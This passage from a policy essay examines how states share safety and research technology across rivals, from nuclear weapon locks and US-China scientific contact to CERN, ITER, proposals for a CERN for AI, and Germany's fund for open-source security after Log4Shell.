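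Like the 2025 ban on Chinese access to American genomic repositories, these measures single out particular countries and institutions, but they do not restrict published results. A Chinese laboratory on every prohibited list can still read an American paper and run the code that comes with it, though it loses the chance to work with the Americans who wrote them.

In 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule for all federal grants that might also affect publication. The rule, which is still pending, would limit international collaboration and stop grants from paying publishing costs. AIP reports that the proposal drew nearly 300,000 public comments.

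### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the arming process until someone enters the correct code, which higher authorities keep apart from the weapon. A thief or rogue officer without the code cannot set off the weapon in the normal way. The earliest PALs were fairly simple electromechanical switches. Later ones disable the weapon after several wrong codes and are buried so deep inside it that bypassing them would require taking the weapon apart. Separate features protect against accidental explosions in fires and crashes.

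The United States first wanted the locks for its weapons at allied bases in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had toured such bases in 1960 and thought the American guard over the weapons was dangerously thin. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. In December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke about them publicly at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. The administration hoped the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. McNaughton explained what the locks were for but did not reveal their circuits or how to build them.

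The funding test makes this an unusually easy decision. The United States had already paid to develop the locks for its own use, so describing them cost almost nothing. S was potentially very large, and G was small because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate. G was still above zero because a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons more widely or keep them at higher readiness. Sharing detailed designs would have been riskier, because they could show how an American warhead is armed and perhaps how to defeat the lock.

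How much the speech achieved is difficult to know, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of nuclear weapons and might have developed similar locks anyway. In 1971 the two governments agreed that each would maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, but the agreement did not require either to share its technology.

### Ideas, devices and trust

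Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether rivals can share it. A country can share a simple device by conveying only the idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded lock was practical, they could design one for their own weapons without American help.

Complex devices require tacit knowledge, which comes largely from experience. A modern permissive action link (PAL) is part of the warhead, so engineers have to know how to fit it without making the weapon less reliable. To pass that knowledge on, scientists from the two countries have to discuss problems in some detail while protecting the secrets of their own designs. They can do this only if they trust one another, which usually takes years of contact.

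Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. In the 1960s, the United States shared a simple idea with the Soviet Union, which required little contact. Helping Russia after the Cold War was more complex. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and in 1994 their governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. By then the scientists had begun to build the relationships required for such an exchange.

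Washington declined to share PALs with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had nevertheless spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, including training, helicopters and night-vision equipment. They wrote that some Pakistani officials feared that American technology inside a warhead might contain a secret "kill switch". The receiving country therefore also has to trust the giver if it cannot inspect the technology.

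Ding offers his account as an alternative to the more usual explanation for these outcomes, which is that states help the rivals they fear least. The Soviet case fits that explanation badly, because the Soviet Union was a far more dangerous enemy in December 1962 than China was in the 1990s. Legal barriers do not fully explain the outcomes either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers it recognises from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, which made assistance to Pakistan legally awkward. But the treaty recognises China as a nuclear power, so it was not an obstacle to helping China.

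The Russian case is harder to interpret, because friendlier relations with Washington in the 1990s had made closer contact between laboratories possible. With so few cases, it is difficult to say how much of the difference between Russia and China came from trust among scientists and how much from politics. The United States was also the country sharing the technology in every case, and only the earliest case involved a simple device. Ding's comparison is good evidence that complexity and trust can matter, but it doesn't show how often they decide the outcome or whether another country would have behaved as the United States did.

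### How contact with China grew and stopped

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how long it takes to build such contact. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of the later cooperation with Russia and China. His account begins well before anyone discussed the safety of weapons.

American scientists tried to restart exchanges with China in the 1960s but made little progress until President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. About five delegations a year then went each way until 1977, and the number tripled in 1978. That July, a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos to discuss nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. One member, Yang Fujia, already knew the Los Alamos physicist Ray Nix because they had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Few people knew that Yang also had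 links to China's weapons programme.

In early 1979 Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, had dinner in Washington with a Chinese physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, not realising that Wang had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. The meeting led to an invitation from Yang, and Agnew eventually became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He went as a private citizen, walked through the tunnels and brought home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. American scientists wanted to know about the ground there because it affects the seismic signals from a test, so contact intended to build goodwill also helped the United States monitor a rival.

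In the 1990s the American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a formal programme on arms control and the protection of nuclear materials. It collapsed at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Cooperation later resumed on civilian nuclear security. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on dangers including nuclear and radiological terrorism. The two governments also opened a joint training and research centre near Beijing in 2016.

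Official engagement on nuclear security has since stopped. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, attributes this to strategic competition. In July 2026, NTI held an unofficial meeting of experts from both countries at the same centre, part of a series that began in 2018. Such meetings maintain some relationships, but the experts cannot commit their governments to anything.

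Hecker believes cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear state. He credits it with a modern system of nuclear regulation and better protection of nuclear materials. He also rejects the common American view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft, which in his opinion underestimates Chinese scientists. Hecker helped run some of this cooperation and has an interest in its reputation. China might also have improved its practices without American help, since it was building many reactors and had its own reasons to avoid accidents. But Hecker acknowledges that China is becoming a near-peer of the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons, an outcome critics would emphasise.

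Hecker's history also describes how the Soviet Union promised to help China build a bomb, then broke off the arrangement in the late 1950s. China continued alone and tested its first bomb in 1964. Hecker thinks its programme did better than it would have if it had kept relying on the Soviet Union. Withholding knowledge from a capable rival may slow it for a while, but it also gives that rival a reason to develop its own.

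### From locks to software

McNaughton could describe a lock without giving Soviet engineers a working one, but safety software that a government publishes is a working tool that anyone can copy within minutes. That makes S larger, because a rival can use the tool at once. It can also make G larger if the tool helps to improve AI systems. A government could still publish a description of a method and withhold the code, which would be closer to what the United States did in 1962.

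Open code may also avoid Pakistan's problem with sealed devices. A foreign laboratory can read the code, remove anything it distrusts and run the software on its own machines. It may still miss hidden flaws, but it needs to trust the supplier much less than a country does when it installs a foreign lock in a warhead.

The skill to use a tool is harder to copy than the tool itself. The same AI model can appear harmless or dangerous in an evaluation depending on how well the testers prompt it and what other software they let it use. Interpretability tools can produce patterns that look meaningful but are not. Recognising such problems takes tacit knowledge. A country with strong AI laboratories will need less help with this than one that is just beginning, so the skill gap gives a state that publishes its research the least protection against its most capable rivals.

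American research-security rules leave papers and code open but make it harder to pass on tacit knowledge. That is sensible if the main danger is that rivals will learn to build more powerful systems, but it is a problem if Americans want a Chinese laboratory to use a complicated safety method correctly. The rules generally depend on who the partner is, so a joint project on preventing accidents can fall under the same ban as one on missile guidance. A government that wanted to share complex safety methods would need to exempt them from these rules, and it would have to start early, since Nix and Yang had known each other for 14 years before Yang came to Los Alamos.

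## Research pooled by treaty at CERN and ITER

States can also share the cost of research by treaty. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has worked this way since 1954. Unusually, the United States, China and Russia all belong to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Both organisations publish their scientific results, but ITER's members keep more of the useful technology to themselves.

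### CERN's convention and its budget

Twelve European states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). It bars the laboratory from any work "for military requirements" and obliges it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. It also limits CERN to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character", mostly on high-energy particles. That limit makes the duty to publish easy to accept, because a rival gains little in trade or arms from learning how subatomic particles behave. G in the funding test is therefore close to zero, and even very bad relations would not change the answer.

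A large accelerator was worth having for several European countries but too expensive for any of them to build alone, like the joint project in the earlier two-state example.

The Convention bases members' contributions on ability to pay. A member's basic share is its net national income, averaged over the latest three years with available statistics, divided by the combined income of all members. The Council, through which the members govern CERN, can cap a share or reduce it for special reasons such as low income per head. According to CERN's budget, the members together owe 1,232.1 million Swiss francs in 2026. Germany's share is 20.44 per cent, or about 251.9 million, while Britain pays 185.7 million and Estonia 2.1 million. Germany and Estonia have one vote each, although Germany pays about 120 times as much.

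CERN sets its members' contributions by a formula based on national income. This makes free-riding harder inside the organisation, because a government cannot lower its bill by understating its interest in physics. Waiting for others to build the machines does not save much either, because a state that joins late must contribute to what the others have already spent on them. That money reduces the other members' payments. A member can still leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

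Since anyone can read the results, governments need other reasons to stay. Members get a vote, access to staff jobs and training, and contracts for their companies. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a member as "poorly balanced" if its share of supply contracts, by value, is smaller than its share of the budget. Germany and Britain are poorly balanced for the year from March 2026, while France, Italy and Switzerland are well balanced.

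Associate members of CERN pay less than full members, get fewer benefits and have no vote. Ireland, which became an associate in 2025, can send representatives to Council meetings, its companies can bid for contracts, and its citizens can apply for fixed-term posts, according to AlphaGalileo's *Ireland to become an Associate Member State of CERN*. India and Pakistan, two hostile nuclear powers, are both associates, so they help pay for the same laboratory.

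CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 full members. The United States is an observer, and China is a non-member with a cooperation agreement. Physicists from both countries can work on CERN's experiments, but their funding agencies help pay for those experiments, since CERN spends most of its own money on the accelerators. Those who only read the papers are the complete free-riders. CERN thus funds a public good, its published research, partly by selling a club good, access to its experiments, much as the Human Genome Project used membership to protect daily data release.

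### ITER's shares and components

ITER began between Cold War rivals, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed international cooperation on fusion at his 1985 summit with President Reagan. Seven members signed the treaty in 2006. The European Union, through its nuclear body Euratom, pays 45.5 per cent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay 9.1 per cent each. Evroux (2026) reports in *Nuclear fusion* that the EU will pay 34 per cent of the operating cost, Japan and the United States 13 per cent each, and the others 10 per cent each.

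These shares resemble an entry fee that gives each member the same rights to the technology, though the host pays much more. They are not based on national income, or the United States would pay far more than South Korea.

ITER's members contribute largely in kind, with their own industries making parts of the reactor and shipping them to France. This suits states that worry about rivals gaining more than they do. Each keeps the factory jobs at home, and its engineers acquire tacit knowledge that they could not get from a rival's drawings. The disadvantage is that the slowest member can delay the whole project, because the reactor cannot run until every essential part arrives.

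The treaty is the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). It requires ITER to publish scientific results, but only after a reasonable time for obtaining patents or other protection. Its rules on inventions depend on who wants to use them and for what:

- **Publicly funded fusion research by members.** A member that makes an invention while working on ITER must license it to all the others free of charge, and cannot revoke the licence. The same applies to older inventions needed for the parts it supplies, except for trade secrets.
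- **Commercial fusion by members.** The owner must offer the others a licence for new inventions but can charge for it. The terms must be at least as good as those it gives anyone else.
- **Use by non-members.** Licences for new inventions must follow rules on which all members have agreed unanimously, so any one member can block generous terms.

Much of ITER's output is therefore a club good. Physicists in non-member countries such as Brazil will be able to read the plasma results, but companies there have no automatic right to the patented method for building the magnets. Members' access is also limited. The ITER Organization receives the trade secrets in a component to build and run the reactor, but another member may have to buy a licence or the finished part. The treaty also does not require members to transfer technology in breach of their own export controls.

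A difference in G would explain why ITER differs from CERN. Fusion could become a large industry, so a competitor that got the technology without paying would gain something valuable. S is small for both, since a better accelerator or fusion plant abroad does little for safety at home. Neither treaty was designed for research meant partly to change what outsiders do.

### Delays and the American departure

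The United States left ITER in 1998, when Congress stopped the funding during the design stage, and did not return until 2003. In the two-state example, a withdrawal would have ended the project, but Europe, Japan and Russia continued ITER and redesigned the reactor at about half the cost. A state with several partners may reasonably hope that the others will continue without it.

The 2006 ITER treaty discourages members from leaving. A member other than the host could give notice only after the treaty had been in force for ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. Licences it has already granted remain valid, so it cannot take back the technology it has shared.

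ITER has run late despite its treaty. The original plan was to produce the first plasma, the hot electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. A plan announced in 2024 moved operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel needed for substantial fusion power, from 2035 to 2039. Evroux puts the construction cost at €18–22 billion. He also notes that in November 2025 the ITER Council considered the work "somewhat ahead of schedule" relative to the 2024 plan.

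The ITER treaty took effect in 2007 and lasts 35 years, with the last five set aside for shutting the reactor down. Unless the treaty is extended or France agrees to a shorter shutdown period, the shutdown would start in 2037, two years before the main experiments. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but only by a unanimous vote, so any member, including Russia, can block an extension.

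ITER's members have kept funding it as commercial fusion has come to seem closer, but they are also competing with one another through their own programmes. China's Academy of Sciences aims to generate electricity from fusion by around 2030, and South Korea decided in 2026 to build its own demonstration reactor. According to Evroux, the American government spent €681 million on its fusion energy science programme in 2025, and only 21 per cent of that went to ITER. Most of the rest supports work over which the United States has more control.

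### Why CERN could drop Russia and ITER could not

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested both arrangements. CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks. That June, the CERN Council announced that it intended to end its cooperation agreement with Russia, which otherwise renewed automatically every five years. The Council confirmed the decision in December 2023, and relations with Russian institutions ended on 30 November 2024. Russian scientists could stay if they had an employer elsewhere (CERN 2023).

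About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 found posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay at CERN. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments (about 0.2 per cent of what CERN's members pay) and equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades.

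The break was incomplete, because CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is formally an international organisation, but nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its staff come from Russia. Existing work can continue, but no new joint projects can start. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's experiments, objected that the institute works with dozens of sanctioned Russian organisations. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, thought it valuable to keep a channel of communication open. Sasha Glazov, who comes from Dubna, feared that young physicists shut out of CERN might use their skills for the Russian military instead.

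ITER kept Russia as a full member. In November 2022 Russia shipped a 200-tonne ring-shaped magnet to France, after sanctions on Russian ships had delayed it for months. The magnet is for ITER's tokamak, a fusion machine that uses magnets to confine plasma in a ring. "Without (the Russian coil), the tokamak will not work," ITER scientist Leonid Khimchenko said (Euronews, 2022). Russia also makes switchgear and equipment to protect the superconducting magnets.

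In May 2025 the Swedish MEP Alice Teodorescu Måwe asked the European Commission about Russia's membership of ITER. In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), she argued that it was impossible in practice to exclude one party without endangering the entire project. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, confirmed in July that Russia could not be excluded. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), a Ukrainian critique, describes ITER as an alarming exception to the isolation of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September that Brussels still faced a dilemma over its reliance on Russian technology.

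Law explains much of why CERN let its agreement with Russia end while ITER kept Russia as a member. Russia was never a member of CERN, so the CERN Council only had to let a contract expire. The ITER treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and adding one would require Russia's consent. Europe cannot withdraw either, because the treaty gives that right to every party except the host. Even if the treaty had allowed expulsion, Russia's contribution would have been hard to replace. Its 9.1 per cent share of construction is worth roughly €1.6–2 billion, and much of it consists of specialised parts that another country would have had to learn to make.

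Neither decision restricted access to the published research. Russian physicists can still read CERN's papers, but they lost the benefits reserved for participants: work on the machines, contact with colleagues and a place on the author list.

### Proposals for a CERN for AI

The psychologist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in *The New York Times* in 2017, arguing that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and that companies had little reason to share. Since then, people have used the phrase to mean very different things.

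In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues outlined an "AI Safety Project", modelled on bodies such as CERN and ITER, that would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. They warned that the project might draw researchers away from the companies where their work would have most effect, and that those companies might refuse access to their models for commercial or security reasons.

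The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has a more expensive plan for a European-led institution that would build advanced, trustworthy AI systems itself. It would cost about €30–35 billion over the first three years, with an average annual cost roughly eight times what CERN's members pay each year. The institution would have tiers of membership and keep sensitive work secure, so non-members would get only part of the output.

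Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to pool European resources in an AI research council, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". Two programmes have followed. One is the €20 billion fund she announced in February 2025 for "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The Commission compared this to a CERN for AI. The gigafactories would provide computing power to companies and scientists, but they have no common research programme, and users do not have to publish what they produce.

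The other programme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), is closer to a research organisation. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. RAISE is a virtual institute that pools money, computing power, data and researchers. It supports the use of AI in science as well as research on AI itself, including its safety. Horizon Europe requires the researchers it funds to make their papers free to read, so outsiders can use those results. RAISE is modelled on CERN, but the pilot's whole budget is less than a tenth of what CERN's members pay in a single year.

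### How far the model fits AI safety

Countries stay in CERN partly because their physicists cannot use a comparable accelerator anywhere else. AI safety research has no equivalent machine. Governments can rent computing power and divide it among many sites. Shared computing would still help universities that cannot afford enough of it, but a state that lost access could replace it more easily than an accelerator. Access to the most advanced models is harder to replace, and private companies own most of these models. A treaty among governments would not provide that access unless the governments also compelled or paid the companies to give it.

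Speed is another problem. ITER's main experiments are now expected to start 33 years after its members signed their treaty, whereas a method for testing AI models can become outdated within months. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because most of ITER's delay came from building an exceptionally difficult machine, which a safety institute would not have to do. But unanimous voting and national quotas for contracts would slow down any organisation. RAISE needed no treaty because it used an existing EU fund, which is quicker but leaves out the United States and China as founding partners.

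The most serious difficulty is capability spillover. CERN can publish everything because its discoveries give rivals little advantage. An institute that trained leading AI models and published everything would help its competitors a great deal. Adopting ITER's rules instead would protect the institute's inventions, but it would also keep safety methods from the outsiders whose accidents its members fear, and S would shrink. The institute could publish the safety methods and restrict the models, but members with different values of k would disagree about which results to publish.

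An institute that included a rival would also have to decide how that rival could leave or be removed. ITER's reliance on Russia for magnets shows the danger of depending on one member for an essential part. An AI institute could avoid this danger by having several members keep copies of the same code and data. A clear expulsion rule would help too, but a government that expects to be expelled in the next crisis has less reason to contribute its best work.

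## Germany's public fund for open-source software

CERN and ITER split the cost of research among many governments, but Germany has funded the maintenance of open-source software on its own since 2022. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, supports existing code that many other programs depend on. Anyone can use and change this code for free, and companies and governments around the world use it, including those that compete with Germany.

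### The Log4Shell flaw

Most programs keep logs, or running records of what they do, so that their operators can trace faults and break-ins. Java programmers rarely write their own logging code. Many use Log4j, a free component from the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

A flaw in Log4j, known as Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. Log4j treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. If a website logged what users typed into its login form, for example, an attacker could type such an instruction there, and Log4j might download and run the attacker's program.

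The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to investigate major incidents, reported that developers had built Log4j into millions of systems. Thousands of other software packages contained it, so an organisation could depend on Log4j without knowing. The board ranked the flaw in Log4j among the most serious in the history of software.

Yet Log4j had relied "mostly on unpaid volunteers", according to Apache Log4j's *Receiving Support from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2023). SiliconANGLE (2022) reports that the Board thought Apache had done many things right but its volunteers lacked the resources to ensure that code was written securely and audited by experts. This is the lighthouse problem again, because each company that used Log4j could leave its upkeep to others.

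A security expert at the Chinese company Alibaba told Apache about the Log4j flaw in November 2021. According to CBS News, Alibaba did not tell China's industry ministry until 19 days later, and the Chinese government reportedly penalised it for the delay. A company that paid nothing towards Log4j had therefore helped to protect everyone who used it, including Americans and Germans. The penalty also points to a risk, since a government that hears of a flaw before anyone else can repair its own systems first, or attack other people's.

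### How the fund works

Log4Shell was a catalyst for the fund's creation, according to an announcement on the fund's website (Shiah, *Securing the Fundamentals*). The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, allocated the first money in May 2022. The economics ministry launched the fund that year and placed it inside SPRIND, a federal agency for disruptive innovation. In November 2024 the fund moved into a new limited company, the Sovereign Tech Agency, a subsidiary of SPRIND. The Sovereign Tech Agency (2024) expected the change to give the fund more independence, and the ministry wrote a dedicated directive to secure the fund's money.

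Developers propose specific work to the fund. It looks for basic components that many other programs need and gives priority to security, resilience and technological diversity. It then commissions the work, which is usually maintenance, security improvements or better testing. Britain's open software for testing AI models needs the same kind of upkeep.

Shiah reports in *Celebrating two years of empowering public digital infrastructure* that the fund received nearly 500 applications in its first two years, for work worth more than €114 million. By late 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency had invested over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies. That is about a fifth of the amount requested, or an average of roughly €390,000 per technology, enough to pay a few engineers for a year or so. The agency also runs a programme for finding and fixing bugs, and a fellowship that pays maintainers, the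 people who look after a project's code.

The Bundestag's budget committee approved almost €29 million in total for 2025, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*. About €18.4 million of that was for the fund itself, after the committee added almost €3.4 million to the €15 million first planned. The coalition behind that vote collapsed before the budget became law, so the agency may have received a different amount.

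### Two projects that received money

The fund announced its support for Log4j in December 2023. It paid for three maintainers, two of whom left full-time jobs to do the work. According to the Sovereign Tech Agency, the core maintainers had never received significant financial support. The three were to improve the documentation and release process, reorganise the source code, and add a test bed for measuring performance. They were also to introduce fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input to find faults.

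Fuzz testing would probably not have caught Log4Shell, because it is best at finding crashes, and Log4j did not crash when it fetched data from another computer. Its designers had intended it to do this, but mistakenly let strangers trigger it. A maintainer with time to reconsider old features is more likely to notice this kind of problem, which is an argument for funding maintainers as well as tests.

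The other project belongs to QOS.ch, a small Swiss company that maintains the logging tools SLF4J and logback, which users download more than four billion times a year. In *Investment by the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2023), QOS.ch announced several years of German support for both tools and for reload4j, which it had started in 2022 to repair critical security flaws in an old version of Log4j. QOS.ch already had support from companies including Google and Spotify, so some of its work might have gone ahead without Germany, though that is harder to say of Log4j.

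Both awards certainly paid for maintainers' time, but it is much harder to establish whether they made the software safer. Flaws as bad as Log4Shell are rare, so a few years without another one would prove little. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Prüfungsbericht Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024* does not address the question either, because it is an audit of the agency's annual accounts and management report. A better test would compare funded projects with similar ones that were refused, for example by how quickly each fixed reported flaws. The agency could draw on several hundred unsuccessful proposals for this comparison, although it presumably refused the weaker ones more often.

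### Why Germany pays for code that rivals use

The federal budget plan gives security as the main reason for the fund. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Sovereign Tech Agency*, the government wants to make open-source software more resistant to attacks, and so make the whole German economy more secure. This is B, the benefit at home, in the funding test.

Germany could not easily keep that benefit to itself. It could pay for a private, more secure copy of Log4j, but German companies buy much of their software from abroad, and those products would still contain the public version. The private copy would also diverge from the public one, and German engineers would have to add every later improvement to it by hand. Germany would therefore lose much of B if it kept its more secure copy secret.

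S is modest but real. Criminals often attack through computers they have already hijacked, so repairing software in Brazil or China can leave them with fewer machines to use against German companies. G is small, because foreign competitors already have the software for free and the fund only makes it more reliable. But security work has one unusual drawback of this kind, which is that German intelligence can no longer use a flaw to spy on a rival once it is repaired everywhere.

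The government's other reason is digital sovereignty, meaning the ability to run the country's digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers. Over 80 per cent of the digital technology used in Europe comes from providers outside Europe, according to a press release from the Sovereign Tech Agency (2025). In it, Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, argued that building common open technology would let Europe "shape its digital future in a self-determined manner".

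Germany seeks sovereignty through open-source software to avoid being cut off from software it relies on, and it can do this while other countries use the same code. A foreign company can raise its prices, and its government can order it to stop serving a customer, but nobody can withdraw open code that is already in use. However, a German ministry that runs well-maintained open software on an American company's cloud computers still depends on that company.

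The European Commission observes in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) that foundations maintain most of the basic open-source components, and that large American and Chinese technology companies provide a massive share of the money and labour. It fears that Europe's competitors contribute so much that they will decide how the software develops, which is close to the opposite of Watson's complaint about Japan. The Commission wants Europe to pay more in order to have a say.

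### What open-source software is worth

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou put a price on this software in *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper. They used one set of data on open code inside companies' products and another on open code in websites. As The Decoder explains, they then calculated two values:

- **The supply-side value** is the cost of writing all the widely used open-source software again, once. They put it at $4.15 billion.
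- **The demand-side value** is the cost if every company that uses the software had to write its own. They put it at $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

According to a paper abstract quoted by Willison (2024), companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, and 5 per cent of open-source developers created 96 per cent of its demand-side value.

The larger figure, $8.8 trillion, overstates what the world would lose without open-source software. Without Log4j, most of the thousands of companies that use it would not write their own logging tool but buy one that a single company had written and sold to many customers. But even a thousandth of $8.8 trillion is $8.8 billion, about twice the cost of writing the software. A big economy's own share of the benefit could therefore easily exceed the cost of a component, which is Olson's condition for paying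 alone.

The two figures do not show that the German fund is good value. They concern the value of having the software at all, whereas the fund pays to make existing software somewhat safer, and an extra euro of maintenance could be worth far more or less than the average. The finding that so few developers produce most of the value is more useful to a funder, because it means a small programme can reach many of them, provided it can identify them.

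### Whether the paying country gains

Nagle tested whether a country benefits domestically from supporting open source. In September 2012 the French prime minister issued Circular 5608, guidelines that required agencies across the public administration to favour open source over proprietary software. The aim was to save money, so the sudden rise in demand for open source was a side effect, which makes the episode useful as an experiment.

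*Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) compares France with the rest of the European Union in two ways. The first, difference-in-differences, compares how much France changed after the circular with how much the other countries changed over the same period. The second, synthetic control, uses a weighted average of other countries, chosen to match France before the circular. The gap that opens afterwards between France and this average is the estimated effect.

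Nagle found that the policy led France to make nearly 600,000 more open-source contributions a year, which anyone in the world could use. But France also gained more than its neighbours did. The number of French companies using open source rose by an extra 0.6 to 5.4 per cent a year, the number of IT start-ups by 9 to 18 per cent, and the number of people in IT jobs by 6.6 to 14 per cent.

These results are directly relevant to relative gains because Nagle compared France with other countries that could use the same code. A likely explanation is tacit knowledge, which people who write and adapt software can take to a new company.

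The circular's effect on start-ups is less certain than its effect on contributions. France created a public investment bank, Bpifrance, at the end of 2012 and began a national campaign for start-ups the following year. Both could have produced new IT companies without the circular, and comparing France with other countries cannot fully separate the effects of policies introduced at almost the same time. The circular changed what the government bought, whereas the German fund pays for maintenance, often by people who live abroad. A German payment to a Swiss company makes German users safer, but most of the skill stays in Switzerland.

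### The funding scare over the CVE list

The United States pays for another part of the world's software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The list gives every publicly known software flaw a number, so that a supplier in Tokyo and a customer in Berlin can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it under a contract with the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

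On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding for the CVE program would lapse the next day. The security industry was alarmed, and CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension lasted 11 months, and CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million.

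The money almost stopped because of how one agency handled one contract, not because of a quarrel with a free-riding rival. Nothing in the funding test had changed, since the list was as useful to Americans as it had been the week before and its price was trivial for the US government. Governments that had used the list for years without paying had no arrangement for taking over.

Other organisations soon began preparing to do without the American government. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rivals were already being set up. A new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, offered to give the list a more international basis. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own database of flaws, and some private companies reserved blocks of CVE numbers.

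CISA and MITRE later renegotiated their contract. In January 2026 the CVE programme's board learned that funding would continue well beyond March, when the extension was due to end. The programme has reportedly moved from discretionary spending to a protected part of the budget, according to daily.dev's summary of a CSO Online report. But even board members do not know the contract's full terms, so outsiders cannot judge how secure the money is.

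Having several databases protects users if one fails. But the CVE list is valuable because everyone uses the same numbers, and competing lists could bring back the confusion it was meant to end. If several governments funded one list together, they would avoid this problem, but they would have to agree on who controls it.

### The proposed European fund

Like the CVE list, Germany's fund is vulnerable because it depends on one national budget. In July 2025 a feasibility study by Gates, Nummelin Carlberg and colleagues proposed a larger version for the whole EU. It would spend at least €350 million over seven years, or about €50 million a year, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). Either a central EU institution or a consortium of member states could run it. A consortium would allow more free-riding, because a state could stay out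 and still use the software, whereas every member state pays into the EU budget.

Many of the proposal's supporters have an interest in it. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that campaigns for open technology, led the study, and GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's open-source code, helped pay for it. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, backed the idea in *EU-STF for funding critical Open Source* (2025) and disclosed that curl had received money from the German fund and might benefit again. These supporters may still be right, but their estimates of what is needed should be checked independently.

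In October 2025, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands set up the Digital Commons EDIC, a legal body through which member states can pool money for shared digital projects. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) reports that by the following spring the EDIC had begun piloting the European fund with the German agency. In May 2026, supporters used OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) to ask the Commission for the full fund.

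The Commission replied in part with its open-source strategy of 3 June, in which it promised an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to pay for the upkeep and security of essential components. With ENISA's help, the Commission would also list the software on which Europe depends most dangerously. The instrument would let Europe fork projects, which means copying the code and developing it separately, if the original fails or falls under hostile control. The Commission also acknowledges that attackers can use AI to find flaws in public code, and it plans to support AI tools that repair them.

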